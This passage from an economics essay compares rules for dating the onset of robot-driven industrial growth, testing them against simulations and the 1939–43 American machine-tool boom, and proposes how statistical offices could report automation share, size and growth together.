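which falls to 5 per cent after five years. With 0.1 per cent, people go on making the other 12.9 per cent of GDP in capital goods for the old economy, and the share takes 13 years to fall to 5 per cent. In both cases, the economy reaches the threshold about half a year after total output has doubled.

The next table compares the rules, with times rounded to the nearest half-year. It assumes that hours in the old economy stay the same and that the capital stock had been growing by 3 per cent a year, doubling every 23 years. In the last two columns, which cover the automated sector, the doubling rule uses total output.

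| Rule | Binder's simulation | 13% of GDP invested in automation | 0.1% of GDP invested in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, all new capital goods | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| First system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubling | Under 1 for machinery; 2.5 to 4.5 for energy, or about 4 to 5 with delays and saving | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Flat hours | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Halving | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The completion rule can therefore date the onset very early or rather late. If a statistical office applies it to the most automated supply chain, it gives year zero. If the office averages over all new capital goods, old plants that still employ people keep the fraction low until the new ones greatly outnumber them. The halving rule gives the best warning in the last column, nine years before the doubling, but a fall of 3 per cent a year in embodied labour would be hard to distinguish from several good years of ordinary progress.

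### The machine-tool boom of 1939–43

A useful rule should also not be triggered by a boom that has nothing to do with robots. American machine-tool makers had such a boom when the country armed for the Second World War. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that their deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* cites the builders' association's figures of $450 million for 1940 and $775 million for 1941, with $1.5 billion expected for 1942. If the industry met that forecast, the value of its output doubled about once a year for three years, as fast as Binder expects from a fully automated economy.

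The boom extended beyond one trade, and output rose as well as prices. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, estimate American metalworking output at constant prices. With 1929 as 100, it rose from 83 in 1939 to 374 in 1943, doubling every 1.8 years. The doubling rule would have wrongly dated the onset of robot-driven growth to the early 1940s.

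Comparing output with its earlier peak would not have prevented this, because output in 1943 was 42 per cent higher than in 1942, which was itself a record. The comparison does exclude the recovery from the Depression, when the same index rose from 23 in 1932 to 82 in 1936 but remained below its 1929 level.

Requiring several doublings in a row would work better. According to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*, the machine-tool build-up peaked fairly early in the war, because factories needed the tools before they could make weapons. Metalworking output barely grew in 1944 and fell by a quarter in 1945, as Ristuccia and Tooze note. Output had doubled just over twice since 1939, so a rule requiring three doublings would not have registered an onset. However, such a rule would also date a real onset later. In Binder's simulation, energy output completes its third doubling after 4.9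 years with plants running around the clock and after 7.7 years at present hours, before any building delays.

The flat-hours rule can be applied to the boom without a waiting period. Machine-tool payrolls grew from 43,000 to 110,000 in the two years to 1941, and employees probably worked longer too. Brown and Clark (1943), in *Earnings in the Manufacture of Industrial Machinery, 1942 (Part 3)*, found that employment in the related machine-tool accessories trade had tripled and total hours had almost quadrupled, so each employee worked about a third longer. If the same was true of machine tools, total hours rose 3.4-fold while deliveries rose 4.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied growth factors into sums, extra hours then account for about 85 per cent of the growth in deliveries.

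Deliveries per hour would then have risen by 23 per cent in two years, partly because of higher prices. At that pace, labour per dollar of machine tools halves in under seven years, while a capital stock growing by 3 per cent a year takes over 20 years to double. The halving rule therefore gives a false alarm, at least on these rough figures for direct labour. Aircraft, though not capital goods, are a clearer example. American workers produced 1.05 pounds of airframe per working day in July 1941 and 2.70 in July 1944, so labour per pound halved in a little over two years. Yet American Machinist reports that the industry's employment rose from fewer than 47,000 people in 1939 to more than 2.1 million in 1944.

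The completion rule also passes the test. Output per metalworker was 64 per cent higher in 1944 than in 1929, so each unit still took about 61 per cent as much labour, without adjusting for longer hours.

### Small closed systems and large incomplete ones

The first-system rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose a workshop makes all its own parts, needs no people and doubles every 1.2 years. If it starts at a millionth of the size of the world's capital stock, it needs about 23 years to match today's stock, or about 140 if it grows by only 10 per cent a year. The date of its first copy would therefore be a poor guide to when industry as a whole starts to grow. That date would also depend on what the workshop imports, since a robot that only adds a fuse to a ready-made copy of itself also reproduces in some sense.

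Suppose that machines do 90 per cent of the work in the whole self-reproducing core, and that the displaced workers can do the rest. Output can grow tenfold before workers run short, which takes just under four years at 0.59 a year. The completion rule would miss this expansion because machines do less than 95 per cent of the work, and the first-system rule would miss it because no part of the core is free of human labour. The doubling rule would detect it. The flat-hours rule would too, because the original workforce is large enough for ten times the output.

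| Rule | 1939–43 boom | Tiny closed system | Whole core at 90%, growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Silent | Silent | Misses it |
| First system | Silent | Gives a date, perhaps decades early | Misses it |
| Doubling | False alarm | Silent | Catches it |
| Flat hours | Silent | Silent | Catches it |
| Halving | False alarm | Silent | Catches it only if embodied labour fell quickly |

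The flat-hours rule does best in these tests, but it could date the onset too late. If Binder is right that the first years of a robot boom might draw more people into factories, hours would rise even though machines caused most of the growth, and the rule would miss the onset until the extra workers had left. A better version would measure the share of growth that comes from falling labour per unit. If output grows at 0.59 a year and hours at 0.18, that share is about 70 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for machine tools between 1939 and 1941.

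Recoveries could cause false alarms, because firms that kept skilled workers through a slump can raise output without many extra hours. Duke and Brand found that productivity in the American machine tool industry grew rapidly in such periods. Requiring output to exceed its earlier peak removes most of these cases.

Falling hours worked mean little unless output is rising. In American machine-tool manufacturing, hours fell by 38 per cent between 1987 and 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing*. The bureau's *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* shows that output per hour rose by 46 per cent over the same period. Together, these figures imply that output fell by about 10 per cent.

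### For and against the completion rule

The main argument for dating the onset from near-complete automation is that it identifies the cause of the growth. An economy can double its machinery by hiring people, running longer shifts or recovering from a slump, but none of these can sustain many doublings. Removing the need for labour can, as in Trammell and Korinek's models. A doubling of output could have any of these causes, but once the residual labour share has fallen to 5 per cent, a shortage of workers need not stop the next four doublings, if people can move to the remaining tasks.

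It can also give early warning. In Binder's simulation, machines can do all the work two to seven years before energy output has doubled, or twelve years before in the model with little initial investment. Governments would have that time to prepare. The warning depends on measuring the most automated supply chain separately, because the average over all capital goods falls too late to provide it.

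However, the rule may give a date long after rapid growth has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, expect a gradual start, with no single year in which machines take over everything. People would help to build the first capable robots, though AI could shorten this stage by designing the robots and managing the builders.

If the start is gradual, the threshold can be reached very late. In the earlier example, the residual labour share begins at 50 per cent and falls at 0.30 a year, while equipment could multiply at 0.59. Output first doubles after 1.2 years, but the residual share takes 7.7 years to reach 5 per cent. A historian using the completion rule would therefore date the onset of growth to a time when output had already grown 20-fold.

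Growth could even begin without robots. If AI-directed workers raised output about tenfold, as Forethought's note estimates, much of the industrial boom would come before machines replaced anyone. This early growth would not be robot-driven, but it would be a mistake to ignore it until machines had replaced 95 per cent of the labour.

Jones and Tonetti give a reason to track how fast the fraction is rising as well as its level. When they stop automation in their model of past American growth, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though the machines already in use keep improving rapidly. In their account, growth came from extending automation to new tasks as much as from better machines. A fraction stuck at 90 per cent would therefore mean something different from one that passed 90 per cent last year and is still rising.

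The base year is arbitrary too. Suppose embodied labour halves between 2025 and 2035. A level that counts as 95 per cent automated with 2025 as the base then counts as 90 per cent with 2035 as the base, so using the later base delays the onset by the time embodied labour takes to halve again. That delay is 2.3 years if embodied labour falls at a rate of 0.30 a year, and 46 years if it falls at 0.015 a year.

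Data on embodied labour also arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published Kaplan (1948), *Trends in man-hours expended per unit, selected machine tools, 1939-47*, nine years after the boom began, although Brown and Clark's wartime figures on hours had come out within months of the year they covered. The delay is shorter now, but in June 2026 the bureau's productivity series for machine tools still ended in 2023. An economy growing at 0.59 a year multiplies almost sixfold in three years, so a completion date based on such data would be known only after the growth it was meant to predict.

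Even under a doubling rule, whether the start counts as gradual depends on which output is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow start, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In Binder's simulation with building delays and half of output reinvested, energy output takes a little over four years to double and then a little over two to double again, which fits that definition. Machinery output doubles in its first year, which makes the same transition abrupt.

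### Reporting fraction, size and growth together

A statistical office can avoid most of these problems by publishing three numbers and keeping two dates apart.

1. **Fraction.** Publish the residual labour share for all new capital goods, and separately for the most automated supply chain that makes its own replacement equipment. Always state the base year and the hours per unit.

2. **Size.** Give that supply chain's share of the world's yearly output of new capital goods, along with its own growth rate. Count only what it makes without relying on capital goods from ordinary factories.

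3. **Growth.** Compare the physical output of machinery and electricity with their highest earlier levels. Split the growth in capital-goods output between extra hours and less labour per unit.

4. **Completion date.** Record when the residual share of the most automated supply chain falls below 5 per cent, whatever its size.

5. **Growth date.** Record the first of three consecutive years in which capital-goods output is at least 30 per cent above its earlier peak and less labour per unit accounts for more than half the growth. Call the growth robot-driven only if the automated supply chain produces most of the increase.

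6. **Revision.** Publish provisional dates from quick surveys of hours and output, then revise them when the full input-output tables arrive.

The thresholds in steps 4 and 5 are judgments, so an office should also show how the dates change if it uses 20 or 40 per cent instead of 30. Under the three-year condition, nobody can confirm the growth date until two years after it, but the office can publish the numbers as they come in.

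| Residual share of the most automated supply chain | Its share of new capital goods | Growth of all capital-goods output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under 1% | Slow | A self-reproducing pilot, important if it keeps growing fast |
| Under 5% | Most | Slow | Labour is no longer the limit, but equipment reproduces slowly or owners reinvest little |
| Under 5% | Most | Fast, mainly from less labour per unit | Robot-driven growth that a shortage of workers is unlikely to stop soon |
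| About 10% | Most | Fast, mainly from less labour per unit | Robot-driven growth with room for about a tenfold rise before workers run short |
| Well above 10% | Little | Fast, mainly from less labour per unit | People working better under AI direction, with growth likely to slow at human limits |
| Well above 10% | Little | Fast, mainly from extra hours | Mobilisation, as in the early 1940s |
| Well above 10% | Little | Slow | Ordinary industrial growth |

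The combination of a low residual share, a small size and slow total growth is the easiest to misread. In the model where investors put 0.1 per cent of GDP into automation, capital-goods output grows by 6 or 7 per cent in the fifth year, which could be mistaken for a good year. The automated sector makes only 13 per cent of new capital goods and people make the rest, but the sector's capital is growing by more than 80 per cent a year. From this, the office could calculate that in about three years the sector will make more capital goods than people do, and that total output will have doubled four or five years after that.
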